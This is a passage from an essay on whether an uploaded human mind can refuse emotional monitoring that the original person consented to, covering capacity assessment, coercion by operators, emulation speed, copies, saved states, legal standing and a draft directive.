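Psychiatrists mostly avoid this problem because assessing a patient is different from treating him. If a patient refuses a drug, a psychiatrist can still watch him, try to talk to him and phone his family before deciding whether his refusal counts. But the emulation is refusing monitoring, which is what the monitor would use to assess it.

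The third step is doubtful, though. Psychiatrists assess capacity mainly by talking with the person, and they have no brain scan that can replace the conversation. The readings Ana authorized cover only emotions. They might show that the emulation was terrified while it spoke in a steady voice, but terrified people can have capacity. Neural evidence would be most useful when the conversation or the record of edits had already given a specific reason to doubt the emulation's capacity.

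### Assessing capacity without the readings

A presumption of capacity settles what should happen when nobody knows whether the emulation is competent to refuse. Under a rule like Washington State's for psychiatric patients, a refusal would stand unless evidence from outside the readings, such as a logged fault or a series of contradictory answers, cast doubt on it. The presumption would not protect an emulation that hid its suffering well, as Ana feared hers might. But if an emulation had to let its mind be read to prove that it was competent to refuse, it could never effectively refuse.

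An interview could provide much of the missing evidence. Dent uses judgments about medical consent to identify the abilities that courts look for, including understanding and remembering the relevant information, thinking in an orderly way and having a sense of oneself. An interviewer could ask the emulation what the monitor reads and what might go unnoticed if the readings stopped, then return the next day to check whether it remembered the answers.

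Standing and Lawlor want the patient's own psychiatrist and another person to help judge a change of mind. Ana's brother might notice something odd about the emulation that a stranger would miss. The interviewers shouldn't work for the operator or the monitor, and ideally wouldn't have seen any earlier readings. Even then, they could miss a skilful edit to the emulation.

Another option is to read the emulation's states but release almost nothing. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports whether anyone is committing a crime there and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. A similar inspector might examine the emulation and report only whether its capacity was in doubt.

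This would help if the emulation minded only that a human being was following its moods, but not if it objected to any examination of its mind, because the inspector would examine all of it. The verdict would also be hard to challenge, since the inspector would have forgotten its reasons. The verdict may also be unreliable until researchers learn to recognise incapacity in neural states.

A short hold would give interviewers time to assess the emulation's capacity without relying on new readings. It could last 48 hours, like the assessment period in Washington. The monitor would stop the readings as soon as the emulation refused, but keep the equipment ready. The consent would end if the interviewers found that the emulation had capacity, or if they ran out of time. If the emulation was in severe distress and couldn't answer, the monitor could keep recording its distress score during the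 hold.

Standing and Lawlor compare temporary restraint to a crew that keeps sailing until the song has faded, then lets Ulysses return if he still wants to. A hold on an emulation would need its own time limit, because 48 hours could be far longer for an emulation that runs faster than a brain. Interviewers also shouldn't be able to renew the hold just because they dislike the emulation's answer.

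The presumption, the interview and the hold would settle most refusals without a reading. A refusal would be harder to judge if the emulation answered sensibly but records showed that someone had altered its memory the week before. A single, narrow reading might then be justifiable if the interviewers could not resolve the doubt any other way. Whoever ordered it would have to accept that they might be wronging a competent person. That risk is easier to justify for one distress score than for a search through the emulation's memories.

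### Reading a mind before asking it

Dent's article combines a short story with a legal analysis of it. In the story, set in 2087, the dead survive as disembodied "souls" at the points in space where they died. An AI called Lucy travels to the soul of Harry Heskes, who died in 2033. She works for a data trader who wants to sell what she learns from Harry's memories. The law allows this only if Harry has the capacity to consent and does consent.

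Harry doesn't know that he is dead. He relives a train journey every day, searching for his lost son. Lucy watches, then enters the memory as a fellow passenger and slowly explains that he no longer has a body. When she says she has something to ask him, he begins to wonder how this is possible, but breaks off, steps into the carriage and closes the door. Lucy reports that he had capacity and "did not grant his consent". The files stay locked as a record, and nobody may analyse them without a court order.

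The law in the story has the same circularity. Lucy has to observe a soul for several cycles of memory before making contact, to find out whether it is the kind that can be asked for consent. Dent acknowledges that nobody could seek consent for the first contact, and notes that doctors don't need a patient's permission to ask for consent to treatment. But a doctor asks for permission before examining a patient, while Lucy has already watched Harry's memories of his son by the time she asks him anything.

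Lucy also keeps watching after Harry closes the door, to see how their conversation has affected him. A monitor should stop reading the emulation at that point and interview it instead, if it is willing. Lucy's employer also wants Harry's data, so an emulation would need a more independent assessor than Lucy.

Some of the methods Dent imagines would be cruel. An AI could tell a soul that it could take him back to Earth, then admit that this was false, to see whether he reacted emotionally. If he stayed calm, he would count as lacking capacity. Nobody should have to become upset to prove that they can decide, and the test would fail calm emulations, whose refusals deserve the most respect.

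The treatment of Harry's silence is more sensible. It is unclear whether he rejected the request or couldn't cope with it, but either way, nobody may use his data. Ana's emulation doesn't have this protection. Doubt about its capacity could lead to a finding that it lacked capacity, which would bring Ana's earlier consent back into force and allow the readings to restart.

Dent explains that Lucy also recalculates the probabilities throughout the encounter, instead of deciding at a single moment. Assessing an emulation this way would require continuous readings, and a biased monitor could wait for the emulation's capacity score to dip before declaring its refusal invalid. The interviewers should assess the refusal when the emulation makes it, and a bad score the following week shouldn't undo a valid refusal.

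Even if Harry had agreed, he could hardly have withdrawn his consent. Lucy would have left, and Dent expects that Harry would soon have forgotten such an unemotional conversation. To withdraw consent, an emulation likewise needs to know that it is still being monitored and be able to contact the monitor. Regular reminders might be irritating, but without them an emulation could forget that there is any monitoring to refuse.

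### A refusal under pressure

Suppose the operator has been mistreating the emulation and wants the monitor removed. The operator threatens to shut the emulation down unless it ends the readings. The emulation understands the threat, weighs its options and says it no longer consents. This may be a sound decision in the circumstances, so a clause that applies only to refusals made without capacity doesn't cover it.

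However, the emulation is refusing under threat. If a threat can invalidate consent, it should also be able to invalidate a revocation. Ana's consent should therefore stand until someone can ask the emulation safely. Similarly, if a woman tells a police officer that everything is fine while her partner stands beside her, the officer can ask to speak to her alone before deciding whether to believe her.

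The emulation may be unable to speak privately, because an operator who controls its computer could record the conversation or read the emulation's thoughts about it. A private interview might require moving the emulation to hardware the operator can't access, or at least having an independent engineer prevent the operator from listening. If the operator refused both, that would be a good reason not to accept the revocation yet.

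Dent discusses a similar problem in contract law. Australian courts can set aside an agreement when one party has a special disadvantage that seriously impairs their judgement of their own interests, and the other party knows or should know about it. Harry might qualify because he is alone, can't seek advice and doesn't fully understand his situation. An emulation under threat may understand its situation very well, but it is just as isolated. It would be unfair for the operator to benefit from a revocation that the emulation had no safe way to refuse.

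The monitor still needs some evidence of pressure, such as the emulation repeating the operator's wording or suddenly changing its mind just before an inspection. A general suspicion that operators are powerful isn't enough, since it would apply to every emulation and let the monitor reject every refusal. The monitor's side could also pressure the emulation, and an agreement obtained that way would be no more valid than a refusal made under pressure from the operator.

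### Protection without consent

Someone may need to intervene even if the emulation never agreed to monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an abuser could imprison, mistreat, copy or kill a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest that society may need an equivalent of child protection services. A social worker who visits a house because a teacher has seen bruises doesn't need the child's permission to investigate, and she doesn't leave just because the child tells her to.

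If monitoring continues for this reason, it is no longer based on Ana's consent. The authority to investigate comes from the danger and from whatever law assigns someone to investigate, so it would be the same if she had signed nothing. Investigators can still use her directive as a guide to what she feared and which readings she was willing to accept, and they should hesitate to go beyond what she accepted.

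The comparison with children fits the emulation's dependence better than its competence. An abused child and an emulation may both be unable to leave or to get a message out. But a social worker can overrule a six-year-old partly because the child is too young to decide, while the emulation may be as competent as any adult. Child protection services also normally look at the home, talk to the child and ask the adults to explain themselves, rather than monitor the child's feelings all day.

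Investigators should therefore examine the operator before the emulation. Records of edits, copies and shutdowns could reveal a good deal of abuse without anyone reading the emulation's emotions. If those records were missing or altered, and the emulation couldn't speak safely, a brief reading of its distress might be justified as an emergency measure. The investigators would need a specific reason for suspicion, and an independent body should be able to stop them.

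Once the emulation was out of the operator's reach, someone could ask it again. It might say that it had refused only because of the threat and wanted the monitor back. Or it might say that it had been afraid of the operator but had never liked the readings either. The second answer would be a free and competent refusal, so it would end the emotional monitoring. The investigators could still inspect the operator's records, much as the police can keep investigating a violent man after his victim has asked them to leave her alone.

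## What do speed, copies and saved states change?

A 48-hour wait for a psychiatric assessment could last five and a half years for Ana's emulation if a computer ran it about 1,000 times faster than her brain worked. Its operator can also copy it, or save its state on Friday and run it again from that state in March. Laws on psychiatric directives don't account for any of this, because human patients can't be sped up, copied or restored from a saved state.

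### Two clocks

Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it. Bostrom and Shulman hold that it is proportional to the speed of computation, so we can calculate it by multiplying calendar time by the emulation's speed relative to a brain. At 1,000 times brain speed, an emulation experiences 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy run by emulations. He treats 1,000 times human speed as typical, though he also expects some emulations to run at a thousandth of human speed. In an earlier essay, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he imagines tiny emulations that live about 260 times as fast as we do. These speeds are assumptions in a forecast, and the first human emulations might well be slow because, on Hanson's account, hardware costs would rise roughly in proportion to speed. The table converts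 some calendar periods into subjective time at each speed.

| Calendar time | At 1/1,000 of brain speed | At 260 times brain speed | At 1,000 times brain speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 11 days | 42 days |
| 1 day | 1.4 minutes | 8.5 months | 2.7 years |
| 48 hours | 2.9 minutes | 1.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 72 hours | 4.3 minutes | 2.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 30 days | 43 minutes | 21 years | 82 years |

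Emergency psychiatric detention in the United States is commonly limited to 72 hours. Legislators kept the limit short because staff may be detaining someone who should be free. For an uploaded mind running at 1,000 times brain speed, the same hold would last 8.2 years. Vermont will give companies 15 days to act on a revocation, which at that speed would mean another 41 years of monitoring.

Renewal dates have the same problem. If Ana's consent expired after 30 calendar days, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 82 years of monitoring before anyone asked it to renew. If the consent expired after 30 subjective days instead, someone would have to ask every 43 minutes. Software that scored the emulation's distress every calendar hour would check on it only once every six subjective weeks. To check every subjective hour, the software would need to produce a score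 every 3.6 seconds.

After three calendar months at this speed, the emulation would also have lived for about 250 years since Ana signed. If Parfit is right that commitments weaken as psychological connections do, her consent would have little force left. But the case for monitoring the emulation might grow stronger over the same period. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, and his 1994 essay suggests that after a few hundred or thousand years they might "go crazy in some now unknown way". No mind has lived that long, so this is a guess. If it is right, a fast emulation could reach the dangerous age within four months, and the only authorization for monitoring it would be consent given centuries earlier in its subjective time.

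### Reviewers who are too slow

If an emulation runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain and its distress alarm sounds at five on a Friday afternoon, it will experience a wait of 7.3 years before the reviewer returns at nine on Monday. Even if the reviewer were at her desk and took only ten minutes to read the alert, the emulation would wait about a week.

The simplest remedy is to pause the emulation automatically when the alarm is severe. The emulation would feel no delay, and any pain would stop while people worked out what was wrong. For an interview, the operator could run it at the speed of a biological brain, so that a 48-hour hold would last 48 hours for the emulation too.

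Slowing an emulation down can still harm it. If its friends keep running at 1,000 times brain speed, it misses 2.7 years of their company for each day it is paused. A Gizmodo article that quotes Sandberg raises the question of whether an emulation has "time-rate rights" and may insist on running in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside the computer. An emulation whose friends all run fast might instead want the right to keep running fast. A pause should therefore end as soon as a person has looked at the alarm and decided what to do.

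A reviewer could instead be another emulation, running just as fast. Hanson expects emulations to do much of their work through "spurs", temporary copies that retire or end after a short task. *Rules*, the chapter on law in his book, describes a police spur that works much like Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, except that it quietly ends if it finds no violation. A trusted reviewer could make a spur whenever an alarm sounded. But that spur would also be a person, and it would spend its entire separate existence looking at somebody else's distress.

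A fast reviewer would also have to run close to the operator's machines, perhaps in the same building, but on hardware the operator can't access. According to Hanson, emulations at this speed need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. If the reviewer were 6,000 kilometres away, a signal travelling at the speed of light would take 0.04 seconds to get there and back. That is 40 seconds for the emulation, so at least 40 seconds of silence would follow every question in the interview.

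The operator may also be able to win a dispute by changing the emulation's speed. If a refusal of monitoring stands unless interviewers complete their assessment within 48 hours, an operator who wants the monitor removed can slow the emulation to a thousandth of brain speed. The emulation then experiences less than three minutes in which to answer questions, so the deadline passes and the refusal stands. A hold would have to specify the speed as well as the hours, and the tamper-proof record would have to show both.

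### When copies disagree

Suppose that Ana's emulation, before it objected to anything, agreed to let the operator copy it. One of the two minds continues its old life at home, and the other takes a job as a translator. Hanson pointed out in a 1994 essay that such minds are identical when they are copied and then diverge as their experiences do. Two months later, the translator wants the readings to stop, while the one at home is lonely and wants them to continue.

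Each copy should decide about its own readings, though there are arguments for making the copies decide together. Bostrom and Shulman allow that closely related digital minds might share some rights and responsibilities, for instance over a reputation or intellectual property, and Hanson mentions the possibility of holding every copy responsible for what any one of them does. But a reputation belongs to all the copies, while only the translator feels the humiliation.

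Putting it to a vote would be worse, because an operator who wanted the translator monitored could make ten more copies of the one at home and win by eleven to one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the rule of one person, one vote would have to change if somebody could mass-produce minds that support a cause.

Decisions made before the copying are different. If the emulation revoked its consent on Monday and the operator copied it on Tuesday, both copies remember revoking it and neither has changed its mind. An operator might promise never to read the emulation that refused, then make a duplicate and read that instead, but the duplicate has refused too. Reading the duplicate could also do harm of its own. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so if the readings are humiliating, the duplicate is a second mind that can be humiliated.

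### Memories in common

The monitor may learn a good deal about the translator from the copy at home, even without reading the translator's own states, because both minds contain everything that happened before the branching.

Genetic testing raises a similar difficulty. Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder caused by a single inherited mutation. Suppose a woman's maternal grandfather had it, and her mother has decided not to find out whether she carries the mutation. If the daughter tests positive, her mother almost certainly carries it too, even though her mother never consented to a test. Clinics may encourage the two women to talk first, but an adult daughter can normally have the test because her own future is at stake. For the same reason, the translator shouldn't be able to veto monitoring of the copy at home. If that copy is in danger, it needs help, even if monitoring it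 reveals things the translator would prefer to keep private.

But a genetic test reveals only one fact about the mother, while reading thoughts and memories could reveal almost anything about the other copy's life up to the day they branched. The problem would be worst if Ana had survived a non-destructive scan. Say her emulation starts to panic for no apparent reason and agrees to let the monitor search its memories for the cause. The monitor finds a memory of an affair that Ana has told nobody about. The memory belongs to the emulation, which may share it, much as either of two sisters may write about their childhood. But it also records what the living Ana thought and did, and disclosing it could end her marriage. The monitor could use the memory to help the emulation but should tell nobody else about it. Ana should know about the search before it happens.

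Monitoring one copy's emotions can also reveal the other's. If the copies branched last week, a visit from their brother will probably affect them in almost the same way, so the monitor can watch one and know roughly how the other feels. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI able to build an accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from public behaviour might violate that person's privacy "merely by thinking". A monitor who infers the translator's moods from its copy does something similar. The inference becomes less reliable as the copies diverge, but they will always share the memories from before they branched.

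Exact copies also create a security risk. According to Bostrom and Shulman, someone could experiment on one copy to find its psychological weak points and then use them against all the others. An employer who wanted the translator to accept longer hours could study readings from the copy at home to see whether guilt or flattery worked better. The translator therefore has a reasonable claim to limit what others do with those readings, even though it can't forbid the readings themselves.

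One copy of an uploaded mind can sometimes benefit from what engineers learn by monitoring another. Suppose one copy stays at home and another works elsewhere as a translator. If the copy at home develops a pain that engineers trace to a fault that predates the copying, the translator probably has the same fault, and the engineers can warn it without reading its mind.

### Asking a saved state

A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation, or the original scan, that someone can run again. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which at 1,000 times brain speed is every 0.3 seconds. Such an archive also records everything the emulation felt, since anyone with the monitor's software could run the snapshots later and take the readings. Revoking consent would achieve little unless the revocation covered the archive.

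Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting a mind's saved states veto later changes to it. After the altered mind had lived with a change for a while, the operator would run the version saved before the change. That version would still have its old motives, and it could judge the actual results instead of a forecast. The proposal is one line in a long list of tentative suggestions, and it leaves open what should happen after a veto.

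Someone might want to settle the dispute over Ana's monitoring in the same way, by running the original scan, explaining that the emulation has lived with the readings for three months and now objects, and asking the revived Ana whether the override clause should apply. This has some appeal because Dworkin's argument requires a real decision about the circumstances that have arisen. The revived Ana could make that decision, whereas the living Ana could only guess at the circumstances.

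The emulation changed its mind after living with the readings, not because anyone edited it to object. The saved state would be judging an experience it had only heard about. If the emulation is competent, there is no reason for its earlier view to win just because a saved state can still express it. Otherwise, a backup made before someone's divorce could overrule what that person wants now.

A saved state would be much more useful for finding out what caused a refusal. Suppose the records show an edit on 3 March, and the emulation refuses monitoring on 5 March. Interviewers could run a state stored minutes before the edit, explain the monitoring and ask it the same question. If the saved state also refuses, the edit probably wasn't responsible. If it agrees, there is more reason to suspect the edit, although two days of ordinary experience could also explain the difference. *Rules* similarly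 suggests using archived minds from just before an important event to infer what someone knew and intended. The interviewers would only talk to the saved state, so they could gather evidence about the objector's capacity without taking the readings it had refused.

### The person in the archive

The revived state would be another person, however it is related to Ana. In Hanson's forecast, an emulation may agree to be archived so that someone can wake it later with an offer, such as a new job. If the woken copy declines, it may be retired or ended, as it agreed beforehand. That copy is deciding about its own future, whereas the revived Ana would have to decide about someone else's while wondering what would happen to herself.

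Ana's last memory might be of going in for the scan, hoping to wake up to a new life. She would then learn that people wanted her answer to one question. If they kept her running afterwards, they would have another emulation to look after and perhaps monitor. If they shut her down, they would end the life of someone who had herself scanned to avoid death. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a press release about Sandberg's 2014 paper, lists among its questions when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting an afternoon, but Ana never agreed to that view.

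She might also have a stake in the result. If a veto meant replacing the running emulation with the stored version, ruling against the objector would let her keep running. Storing her again would postpone the choice between running and deleting her, but she might reasonably doubt that anyone would ever wake her.

Her answer would depend heavily on what she was told. She would probably answer differently if told "it is healthy and finds the monitoring degrading" than if told "it says it is healthy, as you feared it would", though both statements could be true. She would have no memories since the scan to check either statement against, and she might suspect that the whole conversation was a test.

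Hanson describes a device that could help with the briefing. Two temporary copies go into a sealed computer, or "safe", where one can tell the other everything it knows, and only a single yes or no comes out. A copy of the objecting emulation could explain to a copy of the revived Ana exactly what the monitor had seen and why it was humiliating, without telling anyone else. But nobody outside would know whether the argument had persuaded or frightened her, and using the safe would mean creating two more people and confining them in it.

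### Asking until the answer is yes

An operator who controls a saved state can restart it and ask the same question any number of times. Suppose the revived Ana would agree to continued monitoring in only one session out of twenty, depending on the wording and on small random differences between runs. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one yes in 60 sessions is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. At 1,000 times brain speed, 60 one-hour interviews take less than four minutes. The operator can then delete the versions that refused and present a recording of one that sincerely agreed.

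In practice the operator's odds would be better than that, because it could learn from each refusal. A living person asked the same question for the sixtieth time would be annoyed and probably suspicious, but the saved state would not remember the earlier attempts. In 1994 Hanson described a harsher version of this, suggesting that people might reshape emulations' values with something like drugs or torture, rerunning the experiment from identical starting points. He did not recommend it, but he expected that someone would do it if it worked.

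An answer from a saved state is worth very little unless an outsider can confirm how many times anyone has run that state. The first answer the mind gives after a proper briefing should count, even if it is no.

If the running emulation refuses on Tuesday, the operator could delete it, restore Monday's version and carry on with the readings. The restored emulation has not objected to anything. But if a sedative made a patient forget that she had refused an operation, her surgeon still couldn't go ahead as though she had said nothing. The readings should stay off after such a restoration, and someone independent should tell the restored emulation about Tuesday's refusal and ask whether it still agrees.

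## What legal force would the document have, and how should it be written?

Ana wrote instructions for what should happen after her scan, but a destructive scan would probably leave her legally dead, and many documents about a person's care lose their legal force when that person dies. The emulation she wanted to protect would not be a legal person, so it could not enforce the directive or formally revoke it.

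### Dead in law

De Wolf and Platt (2019) note in *Human Cryopreservation Procedures* that US laws on defining and pronouncing death are not uniform. Most states accept either irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or irreversible loss of all brain function as death. Ana would meet both tests once technicians had removed and sliced her brain, and a program that remembers her childhood would not change the result. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can amount to survival, much like waking from a coma. Legally, however, a woman in a coma still owns her flat and doctors must still take account of her directive, whereas Ana's property would pass to her estate.

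A technician who began the scan while Ana was alive could face a homicide charge in most places, because consent is not normally a defence to killing. In Hayworth's story, the patient can choose lethal brain preservation only because his state has accepted it as a method of euthanasia after a long legal battle. Cryonics organisations, which store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, generally wait until a person is pronounced dead.

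Waiting damages the brain. The American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* warns signers that people usually recover without neurological damage only if their circulation stops for less than about four to six minutes. Even under the best conditions, the society expects at least six to ten minutes to pass before staff can start limiting the injury. So a signer who follows current law is more likely to end up with an emulation that can't speak, one of the situations Ana feared.

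### What outlives the signer

A treatment directive guides clinicians in caring for a patient, so it stops applying when the patient dies. A power of attorney also ends at death, because the person the attorney acted for no longer exists in law. The main exceptions concern the body. For example, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) accepts a body donation from an agent if the donor's power of attorney or directive expressly authorizes it. That authorization does not give the agent any say over a mind running on a server.

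Data-protection rights mostly end at death as well. Recital 27 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation excludes the data of dead people but lets member states make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about storing, deleting and disclosing their data. If Ana were French, she could use such instructions for her brain recordings, and perhaps for the scan. The emulation's readings are harder to cover, because the regulation protects "natural persons" and an emulation probably isn't one. If the monitor logs shame after the brother's visit, he may be the only person with data rights in that entry.

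Some documents take effect at death or continue after it. A will disposes of property, so Ana could leave the scan and the computer to someone she trusts. An anatomical gift transfers the body. Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, uses a *Last Will and Testament for Human Remains and Authorization of Anatomical Donation* that gives it custody of the signer's remains and the status of next of kin. Signers can revoke the document only through a later will or similar document that identifies it by name and date. The German company Tomorrow also relies on a will, which covers body donation and *Totenfürsorge*, the right to care for the dead. It is doubtful whether a gift of remains includes a data file made from them.

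California and New York also require consent for some uses of a dead person's digital replica. In California, this right lasts for 70 years after death, and its owner can pass it on by contract, trust or will. It is a useful precedent because it lets control over a computer-generated version of someone outlast them. But it protects only a voice and a face, and only if they had commercial value when the person died. If Ana were famous, her heirs could object to her appearance in a film, but the statute doesn't cover whether anyone may read an emulation's grief.

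A trust would be more useful. It can hold money and property after Ana's death, and the trustee has to manage them according to her terms. Normally a trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court, which an emulation can't do. But the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted, allows trusts for the care of animals and lets the owner name a person to enforce them. It also allows trusts for other non-charitable purposes, usually for up to 21 years. Ana could try to set one up for the emulation's welfare, although no court has ruled on such a trust.

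The trust could also give the emulation's refusal some practical force. The refusal might have no legal effect on its own, but Ana could specify in the trust that it ends the monitor's funding. Similarly, a dog owner could tell a trustee to stop buying any food the dog refuses to eat.

### An emulation without standing

In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) considers several possible legal statuses for an uploaded mind. It might be property, or something closer to human remains, which relatives may keep but not desecrate. It might have some protections without being a person. Or it might be a full person, either legally identical to the original or more like an adult descendant. Each status would give Ana's directive a different effect.

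| Status of the emulation | Who could enforce the directive | Effect of the emulation's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The owner, or a trustee if Ana left it in trust | None, unless a contract or trust provides for one |
| Similar to human remains | Whoever has custody | None, though the law might forbid degrading treatment |
| Protected, but not a person | An official or guardian | Evidence about its welfare |
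| The same legal person as Ana | The emulation | Revokes her consent |
| A new legal person | The emulation, if the law gave it rights under the document | Ends the monitoring, since Ana could not consent for it |

At present, an emulation would most likely fall into the first row. Utah and Idaho have passed laws that explicitly deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, though a court would have to decide whether an emulation counts as artificial intelligence. The emulation couldn't sue if the monitor ignored its clear refusal, or if it wanted the monitoring and the operator locked the monitor out. Bostrom and Shulman argue that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one was born and the other began as a scan. An emulation could therefore have a strong moral claim that it couldn't bring to court.

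Granting partial rights could cause other problems. If the original is still alive, Muzyka considers treating the emulation as an adolescent for three to five years, during which the original would have to sign for most of what the emulation does. If revocation also required that signature, a living Ana could keep her emulation under observation by not signing.

### Forms people already sign

People who arrange for cryonics already sign instructions for their possible revival. The American Cryonics Society's form comes close to Ana's subject. Signers accept that revival could expose them to legal action, embarrassment or loss of privacy, because the technology "may allow access to personal memories". They also accept that they may lose personal freedom or fall into debt.

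Accepting a risk is different from giving permission. A man who leaves his house empty for the summer knows that someone might burgle it, but he hasn't given anyone permission to enter. The society's signers have at most accepted the risk that reviving them will expose their memories. The form doesn't limit who may look at those memories or for how long, and it gives the revived person no way to object.

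It also leaves the decision to revive the signer to the society, which acts when it judges revival possible, affordable and in the signer's best interests, unless the signer's application provides otherwise. The authorized procedures include cloning and moving the brain into another body. Emulation is not listed, though a lawyer might argue that "any other ancillary procedures" covers it.

*Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) describes three possible routes to revival. Tiny robots could repair the preserved brain in place, a computer could correct a scan of the brain so that a machine could build a new physical body from it, or the scan could be used to run an emulation. Some patients might refuse a destructive scan even if no other method could revive them, while others might want whichever method arrives first. Nobody can ask them once they are in storage, so Merkle suggests that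 Alcor provide a form on which members can request emulation. The form would need a separate entry for consent to monitoring.

Even a properly completed form might not bind anyone. In its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor promises good-faith efforts to follow members' choices but keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to comply. It can amend the agreement on 30 days' notice. It can also end someone's preservation regardless of their stated preferences, unless it commits wilful misconduct. The terms rule out a trust and any fiduciary duty, which would oblige Alcor to put the member's interests first.

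This much discretion is understandable in an organisation that may have to look after frozen bodies for centuries with limited money, but it would be dangerous over someone who is awake. It is also unclear how the agreement would apply to an emulation, because it benefits only Alcor and the member. If the emulation is the member, the law may consider it dead, and if it is somebody else, it has no rights under the terms. To cancel, a member must send a registered letter with two witnesses, who declare under penalty of perjury that they believe the member is competent and under no undue influence. An emulation might be unable to sign the letter or find anyone willing to witness it.

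Some cryonicists write letters about how they would like to be revived, for example only on software that outsiders can inspect. Such a letter is a request to strangers, but it can help them if it gives the writer's reasons, which they can apply to situations the writer never imagined.

### A promise made for future copies

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a 2015 story by the pseudonymous writer DataPacRat, sets out the terms on which anyone in 2040 may download and run a copy of LoadBear, an emulated mind. In the story, cryonicists preserved LoadBear in 2028 and scanned him in 2037, and his running copies then agreed on terms for all future ones. A new copy will work for whoever starts him, provided the user doesn't torture him or load him with unreasonable debt for his computing time. The user must also let him contact at least one body on a list of outsiders, which includes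 the governments of Canada and Ontario.

The instrument relies on self-interest. A new copy has reason to cooperate because the user could slow him down or delete him. Over time, people will also be more willing to run LoadBears if LoadBears are known for keeping their word. If a user breaks the terms, the copy considers himself free and looks for another server.

A new LoadBear has not agreed to any of this. His memories stop at his death, and a script tells him on waking that he is an emulation and that the instrument applies to him. Ana's emulation at least remembers signing her directive, but reputation would be a bad way to hold it to that. If operators refused to run emulations that went back on their word, hers might put up with the readings to stay alive, and nobody could tell whether it had really consented.

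Some of LoadBear's terms are worth borrowing, though. He doesn't accept an agreement that a user gets by making a copy drunk. Editing him requires his permission or an outsider's confirmation that the edit is necessary, and restoring him to an earlier state requires his prior consent. He is also guaranteed a way to contact an outsider, which may be the most valuable term because a copy who can't reach anyone can't report a breach of the other terms.

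### A directive for Ana

Ana would do best to use three documents. A will or deed would transfer the scan to her trustee, a contract would bind the operator and the monitor, and a trust would pay them. The directive would form part of both the contract and the trust, so that somebody with legal standing could enforce it. A version she might sign follows, with its clauses in italics.

*1. Purpose. I want to know that the emulation made from my brain is not suffering unnoticed while it is unable to tell anyone. Nobody may use the readings for anything else. Follow these instructions whether or not you believe the emulation is me.*

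A stated purpose rules out using the readings for the operator's own ends. The people carrying out the directive can also use Ana's reasons to decide what to do in situations it doesn't cover. The directive only partly addresses her second fear, that the emulation might speak well and hide its pain, because full protection would require monitoring it forever. A private document also can't stop a court from ordering the monitor to hand over its records.

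*2. Depth. Until the emulation can answer questions, the monitor may read a distress score and the emotions on the attached list. The monitor may search thoughts and memories only to find the cause of an alarm, and only while the emulation cannot communicate.*

This keeps specific consent from being treated as consent to everything. California has a precedent, in that some contracts for digital replicas of performers are unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union. The list will still need interpretation. For instance, fear of a particular person is an emotion, but knowing whom the emulation fears reveals part of what it is thinking.

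*3. Who reads. An inspector program will examine the neural states, report what clause 2 allows and erase everything else it has seen. Its reports will go only to the monitor I have named, who has no stake in the operator.*

This clause keeps people from seeing more than clause 2 allows. It adapts Bostrom and Shulman's memory-discarding inspector, which they propose for detecting crime. Using it for welfare is harder, because legislators have defined crimes, whereas nobody has agreed how much distress should set off an alarm. Someone would have to choose that threshold and might set it too high or too low.

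The emulation would also have to place a good deal of trust in the inspector. Even if the inspector's source code were public, the emulation would need somebody outside the operator's control to check that the published code was the code running, and that the computer kept no second copy of what the inspector saw.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", programs that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. Because an expert party could hide a function in a program that the other party would never find, they suggest that the less expert party design the program and the more expert one check it. A similar arrangement could help here. Someone acting for the emulation would commission the inspector, and the operator would examine it before letting it in. As Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge, this fails if the less expert party can't build a good enough program. A small charity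 could easily be in that position against a large scanning company. And if the inspector needed a mind of its own to recognise suffering, somebody would have to look after its welfare too.

*4. Trigger. Readings may begin when the emulation first runs, and the monitor must ask for its consent as soon as it can answer. The override in clause 5 comes into force only if two independent assessors find, from interviews and the operator's records, that the emulation cannot make this decision or that someone has threatened it.*

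This supplies the trigger that Ana's original directive lacked, and assessors can decide whether it applies without the disputed readings. Ana should attach a description of how she behaves when she is frightened or in pain. Merkle recommends testing people before preservation and again after revival, since someone who wakes up saying "I don't feel like myself!" may have said the same thing before. This baseline can't settle every case, because the emulation may have changed for good reasons since the scan. An emulation that hides its distress and reasons well will never meet the trigger's conditions.

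*5. Override. While the trigger applies, the monitor may continue despite a refusal. If the emulation is in severe distress, the monitor may take only the distress score. Each override ends after seven days by the emulation's own clock, or as soon as it can decide freely.*

This protects an emulation whose refusal comes from a memory fault or an operator's threat, without letting the monitor ignore a competent objection. The seven-day limit is a guess. If engineers need a month to repair the fault, the assessors could ask the operator to pause the emulation, which would spare it more readings but also separate it from its friends. The assessors may also be wrong about its capacity, and the monitor will then have read the mind of someone who was entitled to refuse.

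*6. Revocation. The emulation may refuse by any clear sign and need not give a reason. Readings stop at once, except for the distress score if it is in severe distress and cannot answer. If the assessors do not find that the trigger applies within 48 hours, with the emulation running at the speed of a human brain, my consent ends. The operator must provide a private line to the monitor, the assessors and an outside advocate.*

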